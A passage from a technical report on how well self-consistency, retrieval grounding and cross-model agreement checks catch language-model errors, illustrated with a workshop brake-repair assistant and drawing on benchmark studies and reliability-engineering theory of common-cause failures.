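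Ganesh and colleagues also tested what existing detectors respond to. For each model, they averaged four detection scores, including one based on the SelfCheckGPT idea, separately over right and wrong answers. They then tested whether the two averages differed by more than chance, for each score on each of three benchmarks. The averages differed in 6 of the 12 tests. When the researchers instead compared answers that stayed the same under changed prompts with answers that didn't, the averages differed in 11 of the 12.

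They conclude that detectors pick up consistency and not correctness, which slightly overstates the result. The score based on SelfCheckGPT separated right from wrong answers on two of three benchmarks, and it picked up consistency on no more than two. But on TruthfulQA, where most errors are stable, none of the four scores reliably separated right from wrong answers. The tests also compare averages across models, so they don't show what share of individual errors a detector would flag.

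### Confident errors on familiar questions

A model can also be confidently wrong about something it usually gets right. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for such errors in versions of Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-27B. They selected questions that a model answered correctly every time, put the same questions in a different setting, such as a message from a child who wants help with a school project, and collected the resulting wrong answers.

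For each wrong answer, they measured the model's certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between that probability and the next highest, and semantic entropy. They set the threshold where it best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers still counted as certain, so a check that used this threshold would have accepted them.

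*HACK*, a follow-up by Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), used 56 more natural prompts and the same families of models. The share of confident errors ranged from 9% to 43%, depending on the model, the questions and the measure of certainty.

Subtracting these shares from 1 doesn't give the coverage of a self-consistency check, because two of the three measures use the model's probabilities rather than repeated samples. The experiments also cover only errors on questions that the model can answer correctly in another setting. The share of stable errors could be higher or lower on questions where the model has learned the wrong answer or none at all. The experiments do show that confident errors aren't limited to gaps in a model's knowledge.

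### Changing the question

Defenders of self-consistency checks can reply that asking an identical question is the weakest way to use them. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) borrows a distinction from psychological testing between "sampling stability", which is how little a model's choices vary between runs of the same prompt, and "perturbation stability", which is how little they vary when irrelevant details of the prompt change. An error can recur whenever the same prompt is run but disappear when those details change, so a check that varies the wording or context can catch errors that repetition misses.

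The experiments by Simhi and colleagues support this reply. Every confident error they collected was on a question the model had answered correctly in a plainer prompt, so also running the plainer prompt would have exposed all of them. The researchers selected the errors on this basis, so the result can't be generalized to other errors, but it does show that a confident error can disappear when the context changes.

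The follow-up compared the errors the same model made under different settings. Errors common to two settings made up between 29% and 47% of all the errors made in either. If the two settings produce about the same number of errors, between 45% and 64% of the questions the model gets wrong in one setting also go wrong in the other. Switching settings would expose at least the remaining 36% to 55%.

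Confident errors recur more often than expected by chance. In the original experiments, Simhi and colleagues used semantic entropy to identify Llama's confident errors on quiz questions in two settings. The two sets of confident errors overlapped by 17%, compared with 3% for random subsets of the errors. Even so, if the two sets were of similar size, only about 29% of the confident errors in one setting were also confident errors in the other.

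The software could change the maintenance assistant's context by removing the technician's description of the van's history and sending only the symptom. It could also ask a related question, such as what usually causes a pedal to sink under steady pressure. If the assistant names the master cylinder but still recommends bleeding the lines, its answers contradict each other. If it has learned to associate a sinking pedal with trapped air, both answers will be wrong but consistent with each other.

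Changing the prompt can also change a right answer. In experiments by Ganesh and colleagues, models answered 25–30% of questions on TruthfulQA and Med-HALT correctly, but only 15–20% consistently so. Very roughly, a third of the right answers depended on the prompt, and a check that flagged every change would have raised false alarms on them. If the assistant also looks up documents, it may find different ones when the prompt is reworded, which adds more variation.

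Some of these false alarms come from the paraphrases. Ganesh and colleagues used software to reword the questions in one benchmark and acknowledge that they didn't check whether the meaning stayed the same. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) compared 18 to 21 models on each of six benchmarks. It used only questions with at least five valid wordings, and the typical question had 7 to 10. A workshop could have an experienced mechanic approve a similar number of wordings for each of its most dangerous faults, but not for every report that a technician types in.

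### How much leading models still vary

Most of the models in these studies are small open models from 2025 or earlier, and much weaker than today's best. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with a seed question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic.

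The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Under the strictest score, a model passes a family of four questions only if it answers each one correctly four times, so a single mistake in 16 answers is a failure. The same five models averaged 85.8% on this score. According to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with 97.8% on a single try and 92.4% on the strictest score. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed 73.7% of the families.

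Astra's two figures imply that its errors cluster in a few families. If each answer had an independent 2.2% chance of being wrong, all 16 would be right in only 70% of families, since $0.978^{16} \approx 0.70$. The actual figure was 92.4%. There were $16 \times 0.022 = 0.35$ wrong answers per family on average, but only 7.6% of families contained any, so those families averaged about $0.35 / 0.076 \approx 4.6$ wrong answers out of 16.

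A family with 4.6 wrong answers and 11.4 right ones gives a check something to detect, but the scores don't show how the errors are spread across the four variants. Astra may have failed one variant on all four tries, a stable error that repetition would miss, or failed each variant about once, which repetition would probably catch. When Kelly and colleagues gave credit for success within four tries, all of the top five models could solve every family, so they seldom lacked the ability altogether. That suggests many of the remaining errors are unstable.

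A monitor in use couldn't simply compare the model's answers across variants, because a variant with different objects may have a different correct answer. Kelly and colleagues had the correct answers. Without those answers, somebody has to specify how the model's answer should change between variants, which again means writing metamorphic relations.

The benchmark is also a selective sample, because Kelly and colleagues kept a seed question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that 316 of the 544 questions include an image, and that errors in visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers. Miscounting mugs probably has little in common with learning the wrong cause of a sinking pedal. The results are good evidence that the best models still vary, but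 they don't give a stable share that an analyst could use for the assistant.

### Whether training makes errors more stable

Tan and colleagues found that the ceiling probably falls as models grow, even though larger models are more reliable. They compared Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama models with 1 to 70 billion. Unstable errors became much rarer in the larger models, while the number of stable errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. The ceiling would have stayed the same if both types had fallen in equal proportion. The plan validator's coverage similarly fell when the planner improved.

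Models differ in training as well as size. After a language model has learned from a large body of text, developers usually train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. This could make errors more stable when the model is asked again, because the further training concentrates probability on a favoured answer whether or not that answer is right.

Liu found that all ten samples had the same meaning on 1.0% of questions for the base version of Qwen3-14B and on 28.5% for the version with further training. In another model family, Liu could track the change through each stage of training. The figure rose from 0.0% for the base model to 1.5% after training on example answers, and to 4.0% after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

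Other models changed very little. The figure was 0.5% for Tulu-3, which had also gone through preference training, and 1.0% for Mistral-7B. Liu concludes that the effect depends on the training recipe. The measure is limited as evidence about errors because it counts right answers as well as wrong ones. It also groups answers by the words they share, so a basic model that rambles may look more varied than it is.

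Simhi and colleagues looked only at wrong answers and also found mixed results. The share of Mistral's errors that were confident, as measured by semantic entropy, rose with instruction training from 11% to 23% on one set of questions and from 20% to 31% on another. When confidence was measured by the probability of the first piece of text, the share rose from 18% to 22% on the first set but fell from 40% to 29% on the second. In the earlier study, about 20% of errors had a probability of at least 0.5 in the basic Mistral model and at least 0.9 in the instruction-trained one. If the team kept the basic model's threshold after training, it would therefore miss more errors.

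If training mainly makes the right answers more stable, the check raises fewer false alarms and loses no coverage. Coverage falls if training turns unstable errors into stable ones, which can happen even while accuracy improves. Suppose the workshop retrains its assistant and the wrong answers on the 2,000 old reports fall from 100 to 60, but 40 of the 60 are now the same in all ten samples. The highest possible coverage has dropped from 55% to 33%, and a detection rating based on the old figure is out of date.

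## Checking claims against retrieved sources

A retrieval grounding check tests each claim in a model's output against text fetched from outside the model. For example, if the maintenance assistant has learned that a sinking brake pedal means air in the lines, it will repeat the mistake however often the workshop asks. The van maker's diagnostic chart can expose the error because it lists replacing the master cylinder as the repair for a pedal that sinks under steady pressure.

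### From an answer to a verdict

The check has four steps:

1. Split the answer into single claims, each of which could be true or false on its own.
2. Search a collection of documents for passages about each claim.
3. Judge whether the passages support the claim, contradict it or do not address it. A language model usually makes this judgement.
4. Combine the verdicts into a decision to release the answer or flag it.

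*GANDR* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recounts that FActScore and other early methods scored text claim by claim after it was generated. A plausibility check has to finish before anyone relies on the answer.

The first step, splitting the text into separate claims, can be difficult. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) describes a summary which stated that a woman "was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison". The source text supported the prison term but not the date. The paper's splitter treated the sentence as one claim, so both details received a single verdict.

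Suppose the assistant answers the report of the sinking pedal with procedure BR-14, bleeding the brake lines, and adds some details. The check could run like this:

| Claim | Passage found | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| BR-14 is the procedure for bleeding the brake lines | Title of BR-14 | Supported |
| Bleeding starts at the wheel farthest from the master cylinder | BR-14, step 2 | Supported |
| The bleed screws take 10 newton metres | BR-14, step 6 | Supported |
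| BR-14 is the right procedure for a pedal that sinks under steady pressure | Diagnostic chart: replace the master cylinder | Contradicted |

Only the last claim is wrong, and the assistant never stated it. It is implied by giving this answer to this report, so a splitter that processes only the answer will miss it and the check will pass. Standard instructions can make this worse. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) tells the splitter to leave out advice and instructions, which makes sense for encyclopedic text but would remove the main content of a repair answer. The workshop's software should therefore write the last claim itself from the fault report and the procedure number. A fixed template is enough, because every answer names a procedure for a fault.

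### Evidence from outside the model

A lidar can expose a camera's error because it measures the same road in a different way. Of the checks on the assistant so far, the diagnostic chart comes closest to this kind of independence. The van maker's engineers wrote it from their knowledge of the brakes, so flaws in the assistant's training reports can't affect it. The chart can therefore expose an error even when the assistant makes it consistently. Ganesh and colleagues likewise suggest external fact-checking for errors that persist across prompts, although they found that retrieval during generation can introduce inconsistency.

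The check is only partly independent, because a language model still has to interpret both the chart and the fault report. If a technician writes that the pedal "goes soft at traffic lights", the assistant may interpret this as a spongy pedal, which is a sign of trapped air. A checker that makes the same mistake will look up spongy pedals, find the instruction to bleed the lines and confirm the wrong answer. The checker can also share the assistant's factual errors.

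### Faithfulness and truth

A "supported" verdict means that a claim is faithful to a passage, but the claim may still be false. If the manual misprints the torque for a bleed screw, an answer that repeats the misprint is faithful to the manual but wrong about the torque.

An answer can also be true but unfaithful to its source. Details that a model adds to its source are often impossible to verify there but may still be accurate (Alansari and Luqman, 2025, *Large Language Models Hallucination*). *When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) gives an example from a New York court decision that mentions a violation of section 600 (2) (a) of the Vehicle and Traffic Law. A claim describes the case as one of leaving the scene of a personal injury accident, which is an accurate description of the offence but appears nowhere in the decision.

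Detection credit depends on catching harmful wrong outputs, so the difference between false claims and unsupported ones matters. Flagging a true claim that its source doesn't support is a false alarm, but a benchmark that scores only faithfulness to the source counts it as a success. Such a benchmark also doesn't count a miss when the checker accepts a false claim that matches its source.

### How a wrong answer passes

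*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) examines commercial legal research tools that retrieve documents before they answer. Its examples show several ways a wrong answer can appear well sourced.

A retrieved source may be out of date. LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI answered an abortion question by applying the "undue burden" standard, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022, and cited a real decision that described it. A checker that saw only the cited decision would have found support for the answer. The workshop has the same problem if a service bulletin changes a torque value and the old manual stays in the collection.

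The search may also miss the decisive passage. When Magesh and colleagues asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", Lexis+ AI relied on a source about moral turpitude, a similarly worded but unrelated legal term. A search for "brake pedal sinks" could return only the introduction to BR-14, which recommends bleeding the brakes if the pedal feels soft or travels too far. Without the diagnostic chart, that passage would seem to support the claim being checked.

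Even with the right passage, the judge can err, especially when part of the claim is missing from the passage. In *JuryProbe* (2026), a panel of judges received a reference text and 300 claims with false additions absent from the text. The panel accepted 42. *LLMpedia* (2026) reports that a human expert and a model judge disagreed most often about whether evidence contradicts a claim or merely fails to mention it. Results can also vary widely between judges. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) ran two verifiers on the same 2,000 claims by Reddit's search assistant. One flagged 28.8% as unsupported, the other flagged 11.0%, and both flagged only 8.7%.

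Some claims match a valid source that doesn't apply to the situation. Lexis+ AI answered a question about deadlines under a bankruptcy rule with a case about deadlines in tax court. In the workshop, 10 newton metres may be the correct torque for the 2019 van but not for the 2023 van on the lift. The software can reduce this risk by adding the vehicle's model and year to every claim before the search.

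Omissions are harder to catch because the splitter can't extract a claim that isn't there. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against camping on state land and cited a court case, but left out that the court had struck the law down in that case. The assistant could give every step for replacing a master cylinder except the final bleeding. All its claims would match the manual, but the van would leave with air in its brake lines. A reverse check can catch this by looking for each step of the approved procedure in the answer, but only if the software has found the right procedure.

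### Reusing the generator's passages

Many assistants retrieve documents and base their answers on them, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The check that takes the least work is to give a judge the same passages, but then one bad search can mislead both the assistant and the judge.

Qian and colleagues built a legal assistant in which one model call drafts the answer and another, the critic, checks it. The critic gets the question, the retrieved passages and the draft, but not the reasoning behind it. Two law-trained annotators labelled 148 claims for comparison. The critic flagged 88% of the claims they considered under-supported, and 80% of its flags matched their labels.

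These figures provide little evidence about failed searches, because the drafter and critic shared the same eight passages, from an index that Qian and colleagues had built mostly to deliver the benchmark's own texts. The critic also didn't block any answers. The system released each answer that passed a check of structure and citation format, and only recorded the critic's verdicts. Under DGUV's conditions, such a record receives no credit unless somebody acts on it before the answer causes harm.

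The causes that Magesh and colleagues assigned to the legal tools' errors suggest how much a shared search can hide:

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor retrieval | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Inapplicable authority | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |

The columns don't add up to 100% because an error can have several causes. A second look at the same passages is most likely to catch reasoning errors, where the tool had useful text but misinterpreted it. If it caught all of these and nothing else, its coverage would be 28% for Lexis+ AI, 61% for Westlaw and 49% for Practical Law. These figures are rough because a good judge may also notice that a passage comes from the wrong court.

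A check that follows only the answer's own citations also misses claims that have no citation. Magesh and colleagues saw Westlaw's tool state rules from overruled cases without citing those cases. They suspect that the software adds citations after writing the text and suppresses cases that carry a warning. If so, the claims most likely to be false would have no citation to check.

Separate retrieval avoids some of these failures but is more expensive to run. Even without a second search, the system by Qian and colleagues cost 3.0 to 3.3 times as much to run as a single model with a similar prompt. With separate retrieval, the workshop's check would need four searches for the four claims above, and at three passages per claim, the judge would have to process twelve passages. The workshop can wait, since the van won't leave for about an hour, but a telephone helpline may not be able to.

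The second search must also differ from the first, because the same query to the same index returns the same passages. For the assistant, the second search should use the symptom and the vehicle to find the diagnostic chart, regardless of which documents the assistant used. This can cause false alarms, because the search may find an old edition that contradicts a correct answer.

### Errors that remain after retrieval

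Studies of retrieval-augmented generation measure how many errors remain in the answers. Magesh and colleagues tested three legal tools on 202 preregistered questions. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed support from a source. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on about 17% of the questions and Westlaw's tool on 33%. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) reports a figure of 43% for GPT-4, which had no documents to consult.

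Retrieval may have prevented many errors, but the remaining ones reached the user without a flag, so the difference between 43% and 17% does not amount to 60% coverage. In an FMEA-MSR, retrieval during generation can therefore improve the frequency rating but not the monitoring rating.

The percentages are also old, because the tools date from spring 2024. LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) describes an October 2025 benchmark by the testing company Vals AI in which legal and general AI products matched or exceeded lawyers' accuracy in legal research. Errors still occur, however. beSpacific's *“Hallucinations” by West and Lexis AI?* (2026) describes an April 2026 ruling in which a US appeals court found errors in a brief that a lawyer had prepared with Westlaw's newer CoCounsel.

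Newer models still add unsupported claims when given the source. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) cites an October 2026 test in which the company Vectara had models summarize documents. For the newest models of four big developers (Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic), the hallucination rate lay between 6.5% and 19.2%. Quoting the source doesn't guarantee support either. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) examined clinical answers that included verbatim quotes as evidence for their claims. Depending on the model, the quotes fully supported between 33.8% and 79.0% of the claims that had them.

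### Errors that a checker catches

Researchers test a checker on claims that people have labelled or that researchers have deliberately altered, and count how many of the bad claims it flags. LLM-AggreFact, one of the main benchmarks, contains 29,320 test claims from 11 datasets. Each claim has a source text and a human label.

Hobbs and Hinson, whose company sells a checker, tested it on all of these claims. The checker combines three models, and they also report results for single models. Demir and Canbaz gave seven models the full text of New York court decisions and 3,396 claims, many of which they had falsified with a language model's help. Mulakkayala and colleagues tested a checker on answers that an earlier detector had already flagged. The rates below are averages over the datasets in the first two rows and over the seven models in the next two:

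| Test | Checker | Bad claims flagged | Good claims flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-AggreFact | One commercial model | 66.6% | 10.9% |
| LLM-AggreFact | Combination of three models | 77.2% | 18.1% |
| Court decisions, claims with no support | Seven models | 84.6% | 2.2% |
| Court decisions, contradicted claims | Seven models | 95.7% | 2.2% |
| Answers already under suspicion | Qwen-2.5-32B | 85.8% | 27.1% |

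Most of these results would count as "low" coverage under DGUV's classes, and only the one for contradicted legal claims reaches "medium". Even that result may overstate how well the checkers work, since deliberate alterations can be easier to spot than natural errors. The models also differed widely. The best accepted only 3.5% of the bad legal claims, though Demir and Canbaz had also used it to help build the benchmark. The worst accepted 49% of the claims that had no support in the decision.

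The rule for combining verdicts matters as much as the model. A claim counts as flagged in the table if the judge found it contradicted or unaddressed. If a team blocked only contradicted claims, the seven legal checkers would catch 94.3% of the claims that the decision contradicts, but just 5.4% of those with no support.

Averages over many datasets can hide a weakness that matters for a particular use. In one set of summaries of long news articles, the bad summaries were mostly right but had a single wrong detail. The commercial model flagged 21 of the 57 bad summaries, and the combined checker flagged 33. The combined checker got 15 summaries right that the commercial model got wrong, eight of them because it tested the summary sentence by sentence. A long repair procedure with one wrong torque value is a similar problem, so a workshop that wants to catch such errors should check each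 sentence separately.

Progress on this benchmark has been slow. The usual score is balanced accuracy, the mean of the share of bad claims flagged and the share of good claims accepted. *HalluGuard* (2025) lists a score of 77.6% for the general model Qwen3-32B, and by November 2026 the best systems had reached only 79.5%. Some of the remaining errors may be in the labels. People reviewed 25 apparent false alarms by grounding judges in *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), and none was clearly a false alarm. In 22 cases, the judge had found a real error that the label didn't cover.

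Other results look better than they are because of how the sample was chosen. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) reports that Gemini-3 Flash missed none of the 46 unsupported claims in one human-labelled sample. But the researchers chose the sample so that Gemini had already rejected half of the claims in it. In ordinary use, a checker accepts most claims, so even a small error rate among the accepted claims could leave many unsupported claims undetected.

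### False alarms in long answers

An answer with several claims gives a checker several chances to raise a false alarm. If it flags each good claim with probability $f$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false alarm in an answer with $n$ good claims is

$$1 - (1 - f)^n$$

If correct answers each contained four claims, the combined checker's false-alarm rate of 18.1% per claim would lead to at least one false alarm in 55% of them. The legal checkers' rate of 2.2% would lead to at least one in 8.5%. In a study by Mulakkayala and colleagues, the first detector wrongly flagged 176 answers that human annotators considered clean, and the claim checker then led the software to edit 83.5% of them.

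The checker estimates the probability that each claim is supported and flags claims below 0.5. Lowering this threshold to 0.1 helps only a little, because the share of good claims flagged falls from 27% to 19% but the share of bad claims caught also falls, from 86% to 79%. It would be better for the workshop to withhold an answer only if the claim that links the procedure to the fault, or another safety-critical claim, fails the check. The software can show the technician the remaining flags as notes.

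### From benchmark results to coverage

The benchmarks supply the source text, so they test only the judge. Hobbs and Hinson switched off their checker's own search for this reason. In use, the collection must contain a passage that exposes the error and the search must find it. For errors that a document can expose,

$$\text{coverage} = a \, r \, j$$

where $a$ is the share of harmful wrong answers that a passage in the collection would expose, $r$ is the share of those for which the search finds the passage, and $j$ is the share of those that the judge then flags.

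Suppose the workshop's documents contradict 90% of the assistant's dangerous answers and the search finds the right passage for 85% of these. With the 95.7% that the legal checkers achieved on contradicted claims, coverage is 73%. A perfect checker would raise it only to 76.5%, so the workshop would gain more from improving its documents and its search. If the check also flags claims without support, it will catch some errors when the search fails, but it will also flag correct answers.

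### Where the check earns most credit

The check works best with a closed, well-maintained and authoritative collection. In a closed collection, missing support is a warning. If no document links BR-14 to a sinking pedal, the assistant probably shouldn't recommend it. On the open web, missing support means much less because the search may have missed the right page. A determined search can also find apparent support for many false claims.

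To keep $a$ high, somebody has to withdraw old editions, add new bulletins and record which vans each document covers. Alansari and Luqman describe retrieval-based detection as extremely sensitive to the quality of its external knowledge, and checking against a neglected collection can create false confidence.

An answer that is faithful to its source is more likely to be true when the source is authoritative. The approved torque for a bleed screw is whatever the current manual specifies, so an answer that matches the manual for the right van is correct unless the manual contains a misprint. Court decisions are also authoritative, but they can conflict, apply only in one jurisdiction or lose their force when a higher court overrules them. A legal assistant therefore needs to check the status of each source as well as its wording.

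The claims must also be ones that somebody could look up, such as part numbers, torques, service intervals and the listed procedure for a listed symptom. A claim that the noise in a particular van comes from its left wheel bearing can't be looked up, because no manual describes that van's current condition. Such diagnoses need their own row in the FMEA.

A claim about the sinking pedal can be looked up as long as the chart covers the symptom and the software interprets the technician's words correctly. If the chart has no entry for a complaint, the check can't confirm any procedure, and the software should send the report to a senior technician.

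## Comparing the answers of different models

A cross-model agreement check compares the answers of two or more models and flags any disagreement. The software can run this check even when the workshop's documents don't cover a complaint, by giving the fault report to a second language model. If the assistant recommends bleeding the brake lines and the second model recommends a new master cylinder, at least one of them is wrong. The check can expose an error that one model repeats every time, which repeated sampling of that model cannot do. But it misses errors the models share, and models from different companies share many errors.

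### Comparison and voting

Two models are enough to detect a disagreement. With three or more, the software can also take a vote and release the majority answer.

Engineers were already comparing programs' outputs without voting in the 1980s. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* describes the slat and flap controls of the Airbus A310, which ran two separately written programs on two processors. If the outputs differed by more than a threshold, the system disconnected after a set delay, and backup procedures allowed the aircraft to fly on and land. Swedish State Railways ran two programs to control trains around Gothenburg, and the signals turned red if the results differed. Neither system needed a way to identify the correct program, because each had a safe state. The workshop has a safe state too, because its software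 can withhold the answer and send the report to a senior technician.

A vote is more useful than a comparison when the system has to keep operating. Like retrieval during generation, it can improve the frequency rating in an FMEA-MSR, but it improves the monitoring rating only if a split vote also raises a flag. If two models wrongly recommend bleeding the lines and a third correctly recommends a new cylinder, a plain vote releases the wrong procedure without a warning, whereas a comparison would have stopped it.

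### The share of errors that a comparison misses

Let A be the model whose answers the workshop uses and B the model that checks it. The comparison misses one of A's errors only if B is also wrong and gives the same wrong answer. The undetected share of A's errors is therefore

$$u = P(\text{B wrong} \mid \text{A wrong}) \times P(\text{same wrong answer} \mid \text{both wrong})$$

and coverage is $1 - u$.

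Suppose each model is wrong on 10% of questions, B is no more likely to be wrong when A is, and the two give the same answer 42% of the time when both are wrong. Then $u = 0.10 \times 0.42 = 0.042$, and coverage is about 96%. Now suppose the models have difficulty with the same questions, so that B is wrong on half of the questions A gets wrong, and they give the same answer 60% of the time when both are wrong. Then $u = 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.30$, and coverage falls to 70%. Each model is still wrong on 10% of questions, so their separate accuracy scores would not show the difference.

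Shared difficulties lower the false alarm rate. If every question has one right answer, a false alarm occurs when A is right and B is wrong. Out of 1,000 questions, the independent models are both wrong on 10, which leaves 90 false alarms among A's 900 right answers, or 10%. The models with shared difficulties are both wrong on 50, which leaves 50 false alarms, or 5.6%. Technicians may well prefer the second pair because it interrupts them less, although it misses seven times as many errors.

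The chance that two models give the same wrong answer also depends on the type of question. Two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question are always the same. The assistant chooses among many procedures, so two wrong answers would rarely match if its errors were random, but they aren't. For a sinking pedal, bleeding the lines is the obvious wrong answer, and a second model that errs may well choose it too.

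### The beta factor and its limits

Reliability engineers often describe common-cause failures in hardware with the beta factor, β. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) defines β as the fraction of a component's failures that result in a common-cause failure, and splits the component's failure rate λ into an independent part, $(1-\beta)\lambda$, and a common part, $\beta\lambda$.

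The 61508 Association's *Reliability* gives a formula for two devices of which only one has to work, such as two shut-off valves in one pipe. If nobody notices a failure until both devices undergo a test at interval $T$, the average probability that both have failed is

$$\text{PFD} = \frac{\big((1-\beta)\lambda T\big)^2}{3} + \frac{\beta \lambda T}{2}$$

Suppose each valve has about a 2% chance of failing between tests, so that $\lambda T = 0.02$. The probability is 0.013% if β is 0, 0.062% if β is 5%, and 0.13% if β is 12%. When β is 12%, the common part is more than nine tenths of the total, so improving the valves' independent reliability would hardly help.

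Engineers have tended to assume too low a value even for valves. Hauge and colleagues reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six Norwegian oil and gas facilities and suggested values of 11% to 20%, depending on the equipment, compared with 5% to 7% in the 2013 edition of the industry's data handbook. PDS Forum's *PDS Data Handbook* (2021) has since updated these values.

The undetected share $u$ plays a similar role to β, but a handbook value of 15% for β doesn't justify claiming 85% coverage for a pair of language models, because the handbook values describe valves, gas detectors and pressure sensors. Hauge and colleagues didn't even include the logic units that connect these devices, and the number of common-cause failures varied widely between facilities.

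Language models also fail differently from hardware. The 61508 Association notes that the usual failure model assumes random hardware failures at constant rates. A valve sticks at some point in its life, and an identical valve usually won't stick in the same week. A language model that has learned the wrong repair for a sinking pedal has this fault from its first day in use and gives a wrong answer whenever a matching report arrives. A second model that has learned the same repair will be wrong on the same reports. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* draws this distinction for ordinary software. Redundancy makes hardware more reliable because physical wear causes independent failures, but it doesn't immediately follow that redundancy protects against design faults.

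The hardware method of looking for causes carries over to learned models. Hauge and colleagues distinguish the root cause of a failure from the coupling factor that spreads it to several components. For example, a calibration error is a root cause, and having one operator calibrate every sensor on a tank is a coupling factor. In the workshop, a root cause could be old fault reports that describe worn cylinders and trapped air in the same words. Training both models on these reports would be the coupling factor. The workshop can remove this factor by training the second model on the van maker's manuals instead, but it has much less control over the public text from which both suppliers built their models.

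### How often models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often different models give the same wrong answer. They used existing results for 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, and for 71 models on 14,042 questions from Stanford's HELM leaderboard. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two had chosen the same option on questions that both got wrong.

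On the Hugging Face questions, pairs of models agreed 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% if each model had chosen among the wrong options at random. On Helm, they agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% at random. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on Helm agreed more often than the random rate.

More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies. In a statistical model of the Helm results, two models of average accuracy from different companies agree on about 60% of their shared errors. For two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average, the figure is about 74%.

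This means that an analyst can't assume that the few remaining errors of two good models are scattered at random. Comparing accurate models doesn't necessarily give lower coverage, though, because $u$ also depends on how often B is wrong when A is, and an accurate B may be wrong less often.

Newer models behave similarly on a benchmark of Colombian law. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 questions with four options each. When models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%, while a majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%.

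Giving weak models the same vote as strong ones causes some of the loss, but correlated errors cause more of it. The 15 models had an average accuracy of about 75%. If their errors had been independent, a majority of the models would have been right on about 98% of the questions.

Some shared errors in the benchmark don't come from a shared misconception. Some of the hardest questions referred to a document that the models didn't receive, and one concerned a court ruling from after their training. Another had an option that read "thirty percent (10%)". When a question or its official answer is faulty, good models may agree on a correct answer that is marked wrong.

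Comparing the models' answers could have caught most of Gemini's errors, even though the vote scored poorly. Gemini answered 276 questions correctly and 29 wrongly. For all but 5 questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, so some other model disagreed with Gemini on at least 24 of its 29 errors. A check that flagged every disagreement would therefore have had a coverage of at least 83%. But all 15 models were right on only 95 questions, so the check would also have flagged 181 of Gemini's 276 right answers, a false alarm rate of 66%. A team could reduce false alarms by using fewer checking models or requiring several of them to disagree, but either change would probably let more errors through.

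### N-version programming

Software engineers tried to make different programs' errors independent long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification without communicating. The versions run side by side, and a vote decides the output. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), the idea dates from 1978 but was used mostly in safety-critical systems because N versions cost about N times as much as one.

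The promised benefit depended on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in their 1986 paper. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million further inputs and compared their outputs with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

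Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 126 expected if they had failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Some students had made the same mistake in geometry. A program can test whether three points lie on a line by measuring the angle at one of them. The points lie on a line if that angle is 0° or 180°, but more than one student forgot one of the two cases.

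Eckhardt and Lee had already given a theoretical reason to expect shared failures, which is that some inputs are harder than others. Let $\theta(x)$ be the chance that a randomly chosen version fails on input $x$. If two versions come from the same process without any contact, the chance that both fail on a random input is

$$E[\theta^2] = \big(E[\theta]\big)^2 + \text{Var}(\theta)$$

If the models failed independently, the probability of a joint failure would be only the squared term. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so any variation in difficulty makes joint failures more common than if failures were independent.

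Suppose a tenth of the workshop's fault reports are hard, and a model gets 70% of these wrong but only one in 30 of the others, so it is wrong on 10% of all reports. The chance that two such models are both wrong is $0.1 \times 0.7^2 + 0.9 \times (1/30)^2 = 5\%$, so the second is wrong on half of the reports that the first gets wrong. This can happen just because the same reports are hard for both models, even if neither copies the other and they share no training data.

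Littlewood and Miller extended the theory to versions from different processes. The variance then becomes a covariance, which measures whether inputs that are hard for one process are also hard for the other:

$$E[\theta_A \theta_B] = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \text{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

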